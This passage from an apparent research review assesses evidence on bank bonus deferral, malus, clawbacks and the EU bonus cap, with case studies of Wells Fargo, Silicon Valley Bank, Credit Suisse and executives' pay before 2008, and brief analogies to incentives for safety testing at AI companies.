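In an earlier experiment, *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, Hartmann and Slapničar (2014) gave 153 students a two-period investment task. Each student worked under several pay schemes, which differed in how widely the bonus could vary and whether it was paid immediately or later. Deferral had no effect on the risk students took in the first period, but in the second it changed how they reacted to their earlier gains and losses.

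Students took more risk under the scheme in which the bonus could be negative, but the bonus in that scheme also varied more widely overall. The extra risk may therefore have come from the chance of a larger reward and not from the threat of having to pay. For that reason, the result is not clear evidence against clawback, which also makes an employee worse off after a loss.

All three experiments leave out much of what makes deferral difficult in practice. In the 2018 experiment, the second period was imaginary, so participants learned the outcome without waiting years for their money. The experiment therefore tested cancellation but not the delay, which in the economic models makes long deferral costly and eventually counterproductive. Participants also saw each asset's chance of success before they chose, whereas bankers have to estimate it and may get it wrong.

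### The UK code of 2010

Field studies compare banks that a rule covered with firms it did not cover. The main study of the UK code is *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021). It measures how much a firm adds to systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system, and how exposed the firm is when the system is in trouble. Both measures rose after 2010 for UK banks and for other UK companies, but less for the banks.

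The code may have caused that difference, but the comparison is weak. Other UK companies differ from banks in many ways, and they did not face the new capital and liquidity rules that banks did. Banks in other countries are a closer match. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect Kleymenova and Tuna found does not hold when UK banks are compared with EU or US banks.

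Finding no difference between UK and US banks is stronger evidence against the code than finding none between UK and EU banks. EU countries adopted similar deferral rules in 2010, so UK and EU banks might have changed in the same way even if the rules worked. US banks had no such rules, but US regulators were tightening other rules on banks during those years, which could have hidden an effect of the UK code.

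An earlier version of the research, *Regulation of Executive Compensation* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2016), has more detail on pay. It covered 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies between 2006 and 2012, along with chief executives of EU and US banks of similar size, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016). Kleymenova and Tuna found that UK banks deferred more of their bonuses after the code and that some measures of risk fell as deferral rose. But the deferred bonuses also became less sensitive to performance, the opposite of what the code intended.

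Investors do not seem to have thought the code would hurt bank profits. Shares in the affected firms rose about 5% more than expected in the three days around its announcement. Kleymenova and Tuna suggest that the restrictions may have been milder than investors had feared. If so, the code may have changed bankers' incentives less than its text implies.

Chief executives of UK banks also became more likely to leave without being forced out. The 2016 version reports this increase compared with both other UK companies and US banks, and the published paper reports it compared with other UK companies. Banks may lose capable leaders through such departures. They could also have weakened malus before 2017, when the UK closed the buy-out gap.

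### International standards and bank chiefs' pay

Many countries, including the UK, adopted the Financial Stability Board's 2009 standards. In *How post-crisis regulation has affected bank CEO compensation*, Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues (2020) examined whether these standards changed how banks in different countries pay their chief executives. After the reforms, chief executives of riskier banks received less variable pay than those of safer banks, especially at investment banks. This was the aim of the standards, but the study found no significant difference between banks in countries that had directly implemented them and banks elsewhere.

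That second finding makes it hard to attribute the change to the standards. Banks everywhere had just been through a crisis, and their shareholders and boards had their own reasons to stop rewarding risk. The standards may also have influenced banks in countries that never wrote them into law, and the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

In a 2018 working paper using data on an international sample of banks from 2006 to 2014, Cerasi and colleagues reported that banks in adopting countries changed their pay more than other banks did, and that the effect was larger at banks that had previously lacked a chief risk officer. The abstract of the published version omits the claim that adopters changed more, so the earlier versions are not reliable support for it. The study measures how pay responds to risk, which a bank could change without taking less risk.

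The European Commission received a more favourable assessment of its own rules in January 2016. *Study on the remuneration provisions applicable to credit institutions and investment firms* (Reifner, Neuberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that deferral, malus and the bonus cap "are seen to be effective incentives even at this early stage". Much of the study rests on surveys and interviews in which banks, their staff and supervisors said whether they thought the rules affected risk-taking. Banks and supervisors both had reasons to call the rules they were applying a success. The study also analysed data from banks' accounts and from the European Banking Authority, but the latest EU pay rules had applied for only two years, which is too short for many bad loans to fail.

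The survey evidence is more useful on practical problems, which the respondents knew firsthand. Reifner and colleagues found that clawback clauses caused difficulties under national employment law. Small, simple banks faced relatively high costs in setting up deferral and paying bonuses in shares, although they paid small bonuses and took few large risks. The study could not confirm the industry's complaint that the rules made it harder to compete with unregulated sectors for staff.

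### How banks responded to longer deferral

The clearest evidence on deferral itself comes from the UK's 2016 reform, because it lengthened deferral for some material risk-takers but not for others at the same bank. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) uses the regulator's pay records from six large UK banks for 2014 to 2019. To study deferral, it compares staff at five of the banks between 2014 and 2017, contrasting those whose deferral period rose to five or seven years with those whose period did not increase.

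Total pay rose about 3% more for the first group than for the second after the rule took effect. Fixed pay also rose faster, by 1.5% to 2%, so larger bonuses for good performance do not fully explain the difference. This matches Hoffmann and colleagues' prediction that long deferral leads to more guaranteed pay.

The most senior staff, who moved to seven-year deferral, also became subject to new personal accountability rules in 2016, so banks may have raised their pay to compensate them for the added responsibility. Sakalauskaite and Harris therefore looked separately at staff who moved to five-year deferral and were not subject to those rules. Their pay rose nearly 4% more than that of unaffected colleagues, which suggests that the accountability rules were not the main cause of the increase.

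The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group, though. Pay for staff who had moved from three-year to five-year deferral by 2016 rose about 6% more than pay for staff who had been on five years all along. It rose only about 1% more than pay for staff who stayed on three years, and that difference was not statistically significant. The records also do not show promotions. If banks promoted many of the affected staff in 2016, some of the extra pay was for a bigger job.

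The longer wait alone would justify little extra compensation. If an employee discounts future money at 4% a year, spreading deferred pay over five years instead of three cuts its value today by about 3.5%. Banks deferred roughly half of each bonus, and bonuses were about as large as fixed pay, so the loss is a little under 1% of total pay. Even at a discount rate of 10%, it is less than 2%. Sakalauskaite and Harris likewise conclude that the delay alone does not explain the increase. Staff may also have wanted compensation for the greater risk of losing the money, which would mean they took the threat of malus seriously.

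Banks also reduced the amount they deferred beyond the legal minimum, which left them less deferred pay to cancel, even though longer deferral periods gave them more time to cancel it. For staff with longer deferral periods, this extra part fell from 4.7% of the bonus in 2015 to 2.2% in 2016. It fell less for other staff, from 4.5% to 3.5%. For the most senior group, it fell from 12.8% to 6.9%.

This response did not undo the reform. Staff with longer deferral still had 53% of their bonuses deferred in 2016, down from 55% the year before, and the time until their last payment rose from three years to five or seven. Their extra deferral partly recovered, to 3.3% in 2017, while that of other staff fell further, to 2.6%. The avoidance was therefore small and may have been partly temporary. Banks also did not shift the affected staff from bonuses to fixed pay any more than they did other staff.

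### The bonus cap as a separate tool

Much of the field research since 2014 is about the EU's bonus cap, which is a different tool from deferral and malus. The cap can weaken both by moving pay from bonuses into salaries.

UK banks shifted pay from bonuses to fixed pay for staff who came close to the bonus cap. Most of the largest banks used the higher limit of 200% of fixed pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when an employee's bonus exceeded 175% of fixed pay, fixed pay grew about 5% more the following year than for colleagues with bonuses between 100% and 175%. Total pay grew at about the same rate in both groups. The banks mostly raised fixed pay through role-based allowances, which are fixed payments tied to a particular job. Only about 4% of the staff in the sample were this close to the limit, so the effect on the banks' total costs was probably small.

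In *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2019) found a similar response among top executives when the EU introduced the cap. They collected the contracts of executive directors at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016, and compared directors whose 2013 contracts exceeded the cap with those whose contracts already complied. Banks raised fixed pay and lowered the maximum bonus, leaving expected pay about the same. There was no exodus of talented executives, contrary to the industry's warnings.

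Banks with more affected directors then became riskier. Their share prices grew more volatile and moved more closely with the market, lenders charged them more, and their systemic risk increased. By contrast, in the model by Jokivuolle and colleagues, a cap made banks less risky on average. Colonnello and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the increase in risk. Executives with higher guaranteed pay may put in less effort, and may also tolerate more risk because their own income is safer.

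They describe their evidence as suggestive, because the banks that had to change their contracts already differed from the others. De Angelis and colleagues add that the cap did not bind most EU banks outside the UK, and that many of those banks were still recovering from the eurozone debt crisis, which could have raised their risk whatever they paid their directors.

De Angelis and colleagues studied the UK's removal of the cap in 2023 by comparing UK banks with EU banks, which remained under the cap. They looked at the periods around the government's announcement in the third quarter of 2022 that it meant to abolish the cap and the regulators' final decision in October 2023. They found little sign that UK banks became more likely to default, as measured by the price of insurance against default, or to suffer extreme losses, as measured by estimates of a bank's losses in the worst cases.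 There was weak evidence that the price of default insurance began to rise in early 2025.

Other kinds of risk did increase. Beta, which measures how strongly a bank's share price moves with the market, rose by about 0.3 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second, increases of 15% to 22% of its average level. UK banks also borrowed more relative to the money their shareholders had put in. The two findings overlap, since heavier borrowing by itself makes a bank's shares move more with the market.

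De Angelis and colleagues attribute the rise in beta to managers' ability to hedge market risk. Larger bonuses reward managers for more volatile results, but managers may still worry about their personal wealth. They can offset market-wide risk by trading in the market as a whole, but have no comparable way to offset risks specific to their own bank. They therefore have more reason to add market risk than bank-specific risk, and the study found no increase in bank-specific risk.

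Removing the cap also raised total pay for top managers at UK banks by 18.7% relative to their EU peers, with variable pay up 32.1% and fixed pay down 15.4%. These figures are still unsettled. *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value*, a summary published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2025, had only one year of pay data after the change and reported that fixed pay had not changed. Shareholders saw no measurable gain, as share prices did not rise relative to those of EU banks and returns on equity fell. Higher pay without a gain for shareholders fits Thanassoulis's argument that banks competing for staff drive up one another's costs.

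The bonus cap had little lasting effect on how banks preferred to pay. After almost a decade under the cap, UK banks that had relied heavily on bonuses in 2013 returned to doing so. Their top managers' bonuses rose almost twice as much relative to fixed pay as those at other UK banks.

None of this shows what would happen if a country abolished deferral or malus. When the UK removed the bonus cap, its deferral and clawback rules stayed in force, so larger bonuses also meant that managers had more pay to lose if things went wrong. That may have discouraged some of the extreme risk-taking that larger bonuses would otherwise have encouraged.

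### Rules that arrived together

Any estimate of how pay rules affected bank risk must account for the other reforms introduced with them. After the crisis, regulators raised capital requirements, introduced liquidity standards and strengthened supervision. The EU introduced its bonus cap alongside new capital rules. In the UK, longer deferral, stronger malus and clawback rules, and the accountability regime for senior managers all took effect in 2016.

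Higher capital requirements make the effect of the pay rules especially hard to isolate. They reduce a bank's risk of failure even if its staff behave exactly as before, because the bank can absorb larger losses. In theory, they also lead shareholders to want more care. If a bank becomes safer after both reforms, its accounts and share price cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pay rules.

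The 2016 reform partly avoids this problem for pay, because Sakalauskaite and Harris could compare employees within the same bank. That comparison does not help with risk, which researchers usually measure for a bank as a whole. They cannot tell from a bank's share price or probability of default whether staff with longer deferral made more careful decisions than their colleagues. Sakalauskaite and Harris leave open whether the rules' benefits outweigh their costs, citing the overlap with other reforms, the lack of a comparable group of banks, and the possibility that longer deferral takes many years to show its benefits.

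The comparison between UK and EU banks after 2022 is easier to interpret, since both had been under the post-crisis capital rules for years. But the first announcement came during turmoil in UK financial markets, which could have affected UK banks' share prices regardless of pay. The final months of the study period also overlap with the UK's shortening of deferral in October 2025, so any later change in UK banks' risk could come from larger bonuses, shorter deferral or both.

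None of these field studies isolates the effect of malus or clawback. Doing so would require matching individual decisions, such as the loans each employee approved, to the pay that employee stood to lose. The UK's 2025 reform offers one opportunity, because it shortened deferral by three years for senior managers but by much less or not at all for other material risk-takers. If deferral makes people more careful, the loans senior managers approve should get worse relative to those approved by other material risk-takers. Researchers would have to wait several years for enough of the loans to fail.

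## Company clawbacks and how often money is taken back

The effects of clawbacks are easier to see at American companies outside banking than at banks, because hundreds of these companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily while similar ones did not. Adopters then corrected their published accounts less often, but some of their managers turned to cutting spending to meet profit targets, which does not trigger a clawback. Companies have seldom taken any money back.

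Like the federal rules, these clawbacks generally apply after a *restatement*, a correction to a company's published accounts. Most of the voluntary ones also required misconduct.

### Fewer restatements after adoption

*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) compared 343 companies that had a clawback by 2009 with 1,840 that did not. All were non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest US listed companies. The 343 companies later restated their accounts for 11.9% of the years before they adopted a clawback and 1.3% of the years after.

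The raw drop overstates the effect, since restatements became rarer at other companies too. Chan and colleagues also matched 254 adopters with non-adopters of similar size, profitability and restatement history. The likelihood of a restatement fell by about six percentage points at the non-adopters, and by about six points more at the adopters.

Misstatements took an average of 15 months to come to light, so some from the last years of the sample might still have been hidden. The team still found fewer misstatements after adoption when it dropped 2009, which left about two years for errors made in 2008 to surface. deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also found fewer misstatements after adoption. Both teams found that investors treated the adopters' reported profits as more informative.

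A restatement is a poor measure of honesty here because it also triggers the penalty. An executive who would lose a bonus in a restatement has a reason to get the accounts right, but also to resist correcting errors. Auditors charged companies that adopted clawbacks lower fees and finished sooner, which may mean that they trusted the accounts more. If they also checked less, they would have found fewer errors. The finance scholar Diane Denis raised both possibilities in 2012.

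Companies have some choice over how they correct an accounting error. In a full restatement, known as a "Big R", the company reissues its old accounts. In a "little r" revision, it corrects the past figures in its next report because it considers the error too small to have mattered at the time. *Clawbacks* (2020), a blog post for corporate lawyers, describes research by a Ms. Thompson, which found that 45% of little r revisions made between August 2004 and 2015 met at least one of the guidelines for a full restatement. This shows how much room executives had to protect their bonuses, though it does not prove that they were doing so.

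Rule 10D-1, the current US requirement, covers both full restatements and little r revisions. SEC staff estimated that little r revisions were about three times as common as full restatements in 2021, so including them widens the rule's reach considerably. The staff also expected these revisions to lead to recovery of pay less often, partly because they are less likely to reduce reported profits.

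### Cutting spending instead of adjusting the accounts

A manager who is about to miss a profit target can adjust the accounts, for example by lowering the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. This may lead to a restatement and so to a clawback. The manager can also change what the company does, such as by postponing research. This may harm the company more, but the accounts are still accurate, so there is nothing to restate.

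Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, studied 236 matched pairs of clawback adopters and non-adopters to see whether adopters switched from raising profits through accounting estimates to raising them by cutting spending. In years when companies were using estimates to raise profits, the amount adopters added this way fell by about 2% of assets after they introduced a clawback. But their spending on research, advertising and overheads also fell, by about 2.4% of assets relative to the researchers' model. About 58% of adopters made this switch, compared with 30% of the matched companies.

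Managers used the two methods combined to boost reported profits at least as much as before, with a small estimated increase that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The switch between methods was concentrated in companies with high growth prospects and those whose investors bought and sold quickly, where missing a target does the most harm. Companies that adopted clawbacks and then cut spending or used similar methods had higher profits and share returns for a while, but the gains disappeared after three years.

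The researchers could not observe motives. They counted spending as manipulated when it fell below a statistical prediction, so they would have wrongly counted a company that had good reasons to cut spending in 2008. Comparing it with a similar company in the same recession reduces that problem, and the gap between 58% and 30% is large.

The finding is relevant to AI developers because much of their safety testing is also discretionary spending. If staff could lose pay only for publishing false test results, they could avoid the penalty by running fewer tests.

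Other research found that Russell 3000 companies with clawbacks took less risk in their investment and borrowing from 2005 to 2014 than those without, especially among smaller companies. A bank regulator would welcome this caution, but at a company that depends on research, it could be the same cut in useful spending that Chan and colleagues found.

### Why some companies choose a clawback

All of these studies compare companies that chose to adopt a clawback with companies that did not. Adopters tend to be larger and to have more independent boards, and companies with powerful chief executives are less likely to adopt one. Any of these differences could affect the accounts on its own.

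Chan and colleagues' 2012 study found that companies that adopted clawbacks had slightly more restatements beforehand than other companies. This counts against the explanation that companies adopt clawbacks to advertise clean accounts, and supports the explanation that they adopt them as part of wider reforms. A company that has just been through an accounting scandal may introduce a clawback, hire a new finance director and strengthen its audit committee in the same year. Restatements would then fall even if the clawback did nothing. Matching companies on their past restatements does not solve this problem, because two companies with the same history may differ in how determined their boards are to improve.

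Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, graded the strength of 4,464 voluntary clawbacks from 2007 to 2013 by which pay and employees they covered, how far back they reached, what events triggered them, and whether the board had to enforce them. Companies with strong clawbacks had fewer restatements afterwards, while those with weak ones showed no improvement over companies with none.

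Erkens and colleagues also found that chief executives' pay fell at companies with strong clawbacks. A strong clawback exposes a chief executive to losses from other people's mistakes, such as a junior accountant's error. A company that changed nothing else would have to raise the chief executive's pay to compensate for that risk. If it also improved its controls, the risk would shrink and pay would not need to rise. The researchers conclude that the accounts improved because of a broader set of reforms that included the clawback. Strong clawbacks may therefore indicate a serious board more than they improve the accounts.

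A compulsory rule avoids part of this problem because companies can no longer choose whether to have a clawback. Richter (2025), in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*, describes a study by Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger, who used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that first had to adopt a clawback under Rule 10D-1 with companies that already had one. According to Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025), the newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results sooner. Their share prices rose by about 1% to 2% around key SEC announcements.

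Audit fees rose at companies that adopted clawbacks because of the rule, whereas they fell at companies that adopted them voluntarily. The companies brought in by the rule seem to have bought more checking, which is more reassuring than auditors doing less of it. But the rule also affected the comparison group, the companies that already had clawbacks, because most voluntary clawbacks required misconduct and the new rule does not. It is also too early to tell whether misreporting has fallen, since errors often take years to surface.

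Chief executives' pay did not rise at the newly covered companies. Ilona Babenko and colleagues had warned in an earlier version of their work that a compulsory rule might raise pay or lead boards to grant bonuses not tied to financial targets. Their study covered 242 voluntary adopters, according to Strategic Finance's *Clawback provisions for executive compensation*. UK banks, by contrast, did raise pay after regulators lengthened deferral. A likely reason is that Rule 10D-1 recovers only the part of a bonus that an executive should never have received, so an honest executive with good accountants needs little extra pay to compensate for the rule.

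### How often companies recover pay

For most of the history of section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC has rarely enforced it, although hundreds of companies restated their accounts each year after Congress passed the law in 2002. In July 2009, the SEC used the section for the first time against an executive whom it did not accuse of any other violation, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto. Chan and colleagues' 2012 study notes that by September 2011 the SEC had brought similar cases involving nine more companies and had succeeded in five in total. The law did not make clear what counted as misconduct or whether the executive had to be personally involved, and the SEC had limited staff to litigate these questions.

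Voluntary clawbacks did little better, as most companies that had a clawback policy and restated their accounts because of misconduct took nothing back. The clothing company Warnaco was an exception, recovering incentive pay from three executives in 2006. After restating its 2007 and 2008 accounts, Skilled Healthcare instead cut its chief executive's 2009 bonus by 20%, which was easier than asking for money back.

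Rule 10D-1 has made clawbacks easier to count. Companies must now tick a box on the cover of their annual report if the report corrects past accounts, and another if they had to analyse whether to recover pay. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the newsletter Deep Quarry, tracks these filings. The figures below come from National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) and, for the first half of 2026, from Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*.

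| Period | Companies correcting past accounts | Companies reporting a recovery analysis | Clawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 289 | 53 | 2 |
| 2025 | 235 | 90 | 8 |
| First half of 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

That makes 14 clawbacks from 200 reported analyses, or 7%. Four companies had not finished their analysis when they filed in the first half of 2026, so the number of clawbacks may rise a little.

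Clawbacks can be rare even when boards follow the rule, because some accounting corrections don't affect bonuses. If a company pays bonuses based on sales and then corrects its tax bill, no executive has been overpaid. The sums recovered can also be small compared with the error. In April 2025 the department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 in executive bonuses after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years, according to Leeds School of Business.

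These counts exclude malus, because the rule concerns pay that executives have already received. Banks' use of malus is harder to count. EU banks must disclose how much deferred pay they cut each year for performance reasons, but those totals don't show what each person did or how much the bank could have taken. Three well-known bank cases better show how malus and clawback differ in practice.

### Wells Fargo

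In September 2016 the US bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice, and its shareholders bore the penalties.

The board turned to executives' pay later that month, a week after senators questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, at a public hearing. Stumpf gave up unvested shares worth about $41 million, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, gave up about $19 million. In April 2017, after an investigation by the independent directors, the board reclaimed a further $28 million that it had paid Stumpf in March 2016. It also cancelled Tolstedt's remaining share options, worth about $47 million.

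The bank took about $135 million from the two executives, an unusually large amount. About four-fifths of it was in shares and options that the bank could simply cancel, and only $28 million had already been paid.

The case shows that a company can recover pay, but it is doubtful evidence that the threat of recovery deters misconduct. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in December 2013, almost three years before the board cut either executive's pay. The practice continued throughout that time, even though Stumpf and Tolstedt had tens of millions of dollars at risk.

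### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had sold about $3.6 million of shares on 27 February under a trading plan he had adopted a month earlier. Staff received their annual bonuses hours before regulators closed the bank.

By then, malus could cancel almost nothing of value, because the executives' unvested pay was largely in shares of the parent company, which filed for bankruptcy a week later. The executives lost money on their shares along with other shareholders, but shares could not provide a fund to draw on after a failure. The pay that still had value was the cash and sale proceeds that executives had already taken.

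No authority had a simple way to recover that money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which winds up failed US banks, can reclaim up to two years' pay from the senior executives responsible for a failure, but only when the government uses a special procedure for large financial companies. The FDIC wound up Silicon Valley Bank under ordinary banking law, so it could not use this power. A week after the failure, President Biden asked Congress to widen the power. In January 2025, almost two years after the failure, the FDIC sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for mismanagement. It has to prove fault and then collect damages, which is much harder than withholding a bonus.

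### Credit Suisse

The Swiss government supported Credit Suisse with emergency loans in March 2023 and arranged its takeover by UBS. On 5 April, it instructed its finance department to cut the unpaid bonuses of the bank's top three levels of management. It told the bank only to examine whether it could recover pay that managers had already received, as Markets Media's *Swiss Government Cuts Credit Suisse Bonuses* (2023) reported.

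The department issued the order on 23 May 2023. Members of the executive board lost all their outstanding bonuses, managers one level down lost half, and those two levels down lost a quarter. The order covered about 1,000 people, and the department estimated that they would lose 50 to 60 million Swiss francs in total, an average of roughly 55,000 each.

Twelve managers, none of them on the executive board, challenged the cuts and won in the first court. The Federal Administrative Court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025) explains that the bonuses were contractual claims, which the Swiss constitution protects as property. The government relied on article 10a of the Banking Act, which allows measures on pay while a bank is receiving state aid. The judges held that this article allows bonuses to be suspended temporarily but not cancelled. All the aid had ended by 11 August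 2023.

The government and UBS appealed, and the Federal Supreme Court kept the bonuses frozen in the meantime, according to bluewin's *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers*. On 15 October 2026 the court published its decision that the cuts were lawful, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). The court found that article 10a was a sufficient legal basis. It reasoned that public money should not pay for bonuses linked to the period in which the crisis arose, even though the bank later repaid the emergency loans, according to La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026).

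### What made recovery possible

The Swiss government won its case more than three years after ordering the cuts, and it could wait that long because UBS still had the money. If Credit Suisse had already paid the bonuses, UBS would have had to pursue about 1,000 people, many of them former employees and some of them abroad, for an average of 55,000 francs each. Many of those claims would hardly have been worth the legal costs.

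It also matters who makes the decision. A board has to take money from colleagues, or from a company leader it was supposed to supervise, and doing so may give other claimants an admission to use against the company. At Wells Fargo the board acted only after a public scandal. The Swiss finance department had fewer such ties to Credit Suisse, and taxpayers had just taken on a large risk for the bank.

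The trigger in the Swiss case was state aid, which had indisputably been given. The department did not have to show that any manager was at fault. The Federal Administrative Court noted that neither the department nor UBS could show that any of the twelve managers had caused excessive risks through wrongdoing. Under a rule that required personal fault, all twelve would probably have kept their money.

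This kind of trigger makes money easier to collect but may do less to change behaviour. A manager two levels below the executive board lost a quarter of an outstanding bonus regardless of how careful they had been, and could have done little to prevent the bank's collapse. A fault-based trigger rewards individual care in principle, but the employer then has to prove who was careless, and such cases may never be brought, as happened often under section 304. Rule 10D-1 uses a calculation instead of a finding of fault, though companies still decide whether an error is material enough to correct.

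### Does a rarely used clawback still deter?

Defenders of clawbacks can reply that recoveries are rare because the threat works. If executives believe they could lose their pay, they behave well and boards never have to take it back. This argument is sound in principle, but it depends on how much an executive stands to lose.

Suppose an executive can gain a $400,000 bonus by overstating profits, with a 20% chance of being caught. If the only consequence is returning the $400,000, the executive still gains $320,000 on average. A rule that recovers only the excess pay leaves a caught executive no worse off than before, so detection would have to be certain to remove the incentive. Tax can lower that threshold. An executive who paid 40% tax on the bonus and cannot get it back keeps $240,000 but must repay $400,000 if caught, so they break even at a 60% chance of detection.

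If the chance of being caught is 20%, the rule would deter an executive only if being caught also meant losing another $1.6 million, ignoring tax, through dismissal, fines or a damaged career. Those losses may well be large enough, but boards could already dismiss executives before clawbacks existed. A public clawback may still add to the damage by naming the person responsible. Executives can lose more under the UK rules than under Rule 10D-1, because the UK rules can reach a whole bonus.

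Before Rule 10D-1, companies continued to restate their accounts because of misconduct, and most of those that had a clawback policy did not use it. This suggests that recoveries were rare, at least under voluntary policies, because companies did not enforce them rather than because a credible threat of recovery deterred misconduct. If the threat were the explanation, the events that should trigger recovery would also be rare, and recovery would usually follow when one occurred.

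Companies reported 19% fewer corrections in 2025 than in 2024, and 16% fewer in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. This could be an early sign of deterrence. But the SEC's action against the audit firm BF Borgers in May 2024 probably inflated that year's figure, because new auditors then went back over its clients' accounts and found errors. Executives may also have become more reluctant to admit mistakes.

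To separate these explanations, researchers would need a measure of accounting errors that executives do not control, such as the results of re-auditing a random sample of companies. If clawbacks deter misreporting, those audits should find fewer errors after the rule took effect, with the largest drop at companies where executives' bonuses depend most on reported profits. If executives are hiding errors instead, reported corrections would fall but the audits would find as many errors as before.

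For each correction, companies could also publish how much pay depended on the wrong figures and how much they recovered. Readers could then distinguish a company that found no excess pay from one that found $5 million and recovered none of it. For bank bonuses, supervisors could publish anonymous records of each case in which a bank had grounds for malus or clawback, showing how much was still unpaid, how much had already been paid, and how much the bank took from each.

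## Whether later penalties restrain people who believe they are safe

A later penalty deters people in proportion to how likely they think it is. Suppose an AI company will owe $1 billion if a system it releases causes a serious accident, and the true chance of an accident is 3%. The expected penalty is $30 million, but managers who believe the chance is 0.3% will estimate it at $3 million. They would turn down a $10 million safeguard that prevented the accident, even though it would save the company $30 million on average.

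A penalty ten times as large would make up for this particular mistake, but only if the regulator knew how wrong the managers were and the company could pay $10 billion. No penalty would deter someone who puts the chance of an accident at zero. Penalties on pay have the same weakness. If a manager would lose a £1 million bonus after an accident, the same mistake makes the expected loss seem to be £3,000 instead of £30,000.

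How much clawbacks could have helped prevent the 2008 crisis therefore depends on what bankers believed at the time. Keeping bonuses at risk for longer should have made bankers more careful if they knew their bets were dangerous and made them because the bonuses came early. It would have changed little if they thought the bets were safe.

### The dispute over 2008

James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, and Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers, each lost more than $900 million on paper when their banks collapsed that year. Some commentators concluded that neither man could have seen the danger, so pay was not to blame.

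Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected in *The Wages of Failure* that these losses should be weighed against what the executives had already taken out. They used securities filings to add up those amounts for the top five executives at each bank since 2000.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 (January 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
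| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of shares left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |

Both executive teams made large net gains, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank reclaimed any bonuses. Both banks made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they were awarded, but these executives had served for so long that an old award became eligible for sale every year, so they always had some reason to care about the current share price.

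If incentives did drive the risk-taking, a clawback would need to cover more than cash bonuses, which made up only about a fifth of what the two teams took out. The UK rules also cover bonuses paid in shares.

The totals do not prove that the executives knowingly gambled. They would have made much more if their banks had survived, and they kept millions of shares that they could have sold in 2007. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who saw no danger would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme. They argue that the incentives were bad and that nobody can rule out their influence.

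*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tests whether poor incentives caused the losses at 95 US banks. Banks whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake did worse, although they should have done better if poor incentives were the cause. The paper measures this stake as the dollars a chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. Where that figure was one standard deviation higher at the end of 2006, the bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and share options did not predict worse returns after adjusting for the bank's size and other characteristics.

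The chief executives also failed to sell their shares in time to avoid losses. They lost an average of $31.5 million, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales during the crisis, and a search of the filings found no hedging.

Shareholders can gain from risks that fall partly on lenders and taxpayers, and a large shareholding gives a chief executive the same incentive. This could explain why banks whose chief executives held large stakes did worse, even if those executives had no mistaken beliefs. It doesn't explain as easily why they kept their shares as prices fell.

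The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Someone who risks that much without seeing the danger will hardly become more careful because a clawback also puts one year's bonus at risk.

Chief executives may have been too far from the mortgage business to know what was happening in it. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, therefore studied what the mid-level managers who traded and priced packages of mortgages did with their own homes. They drew 400 of these managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their property dealings through public records. For comparison, they also traced the dealings of 400 equity analysts, who mostly worked for similar firms, and 400 lawyers outside property law.

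The mortgage specialists did not act like people who expected a crash, who should have sold homes or at least avoided buying more. In 2005 they bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one 12.1 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. The specialists were also no quicker to sell before the crash, and they did worse on their property dealings than either comparison group.

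Rising pay may explain some of the buying. Among those who bought homes, the specialists' average income rose 37% from 2000–2003 to 2004–2006, and the analysts' rose 16%. The records don't show whether anyone bet against the housing market in other ways. The specialists were not subprime borrowers, so their purchases reveal little about what they thought of the loans they were packaging. Still, people who expected a nationwide housing crash would be unlikely to buy a second house, so it is hard to believe that most of the specialists knowingly sold their clients investments they expected to fail.

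### Banks run by overconfident chiefs

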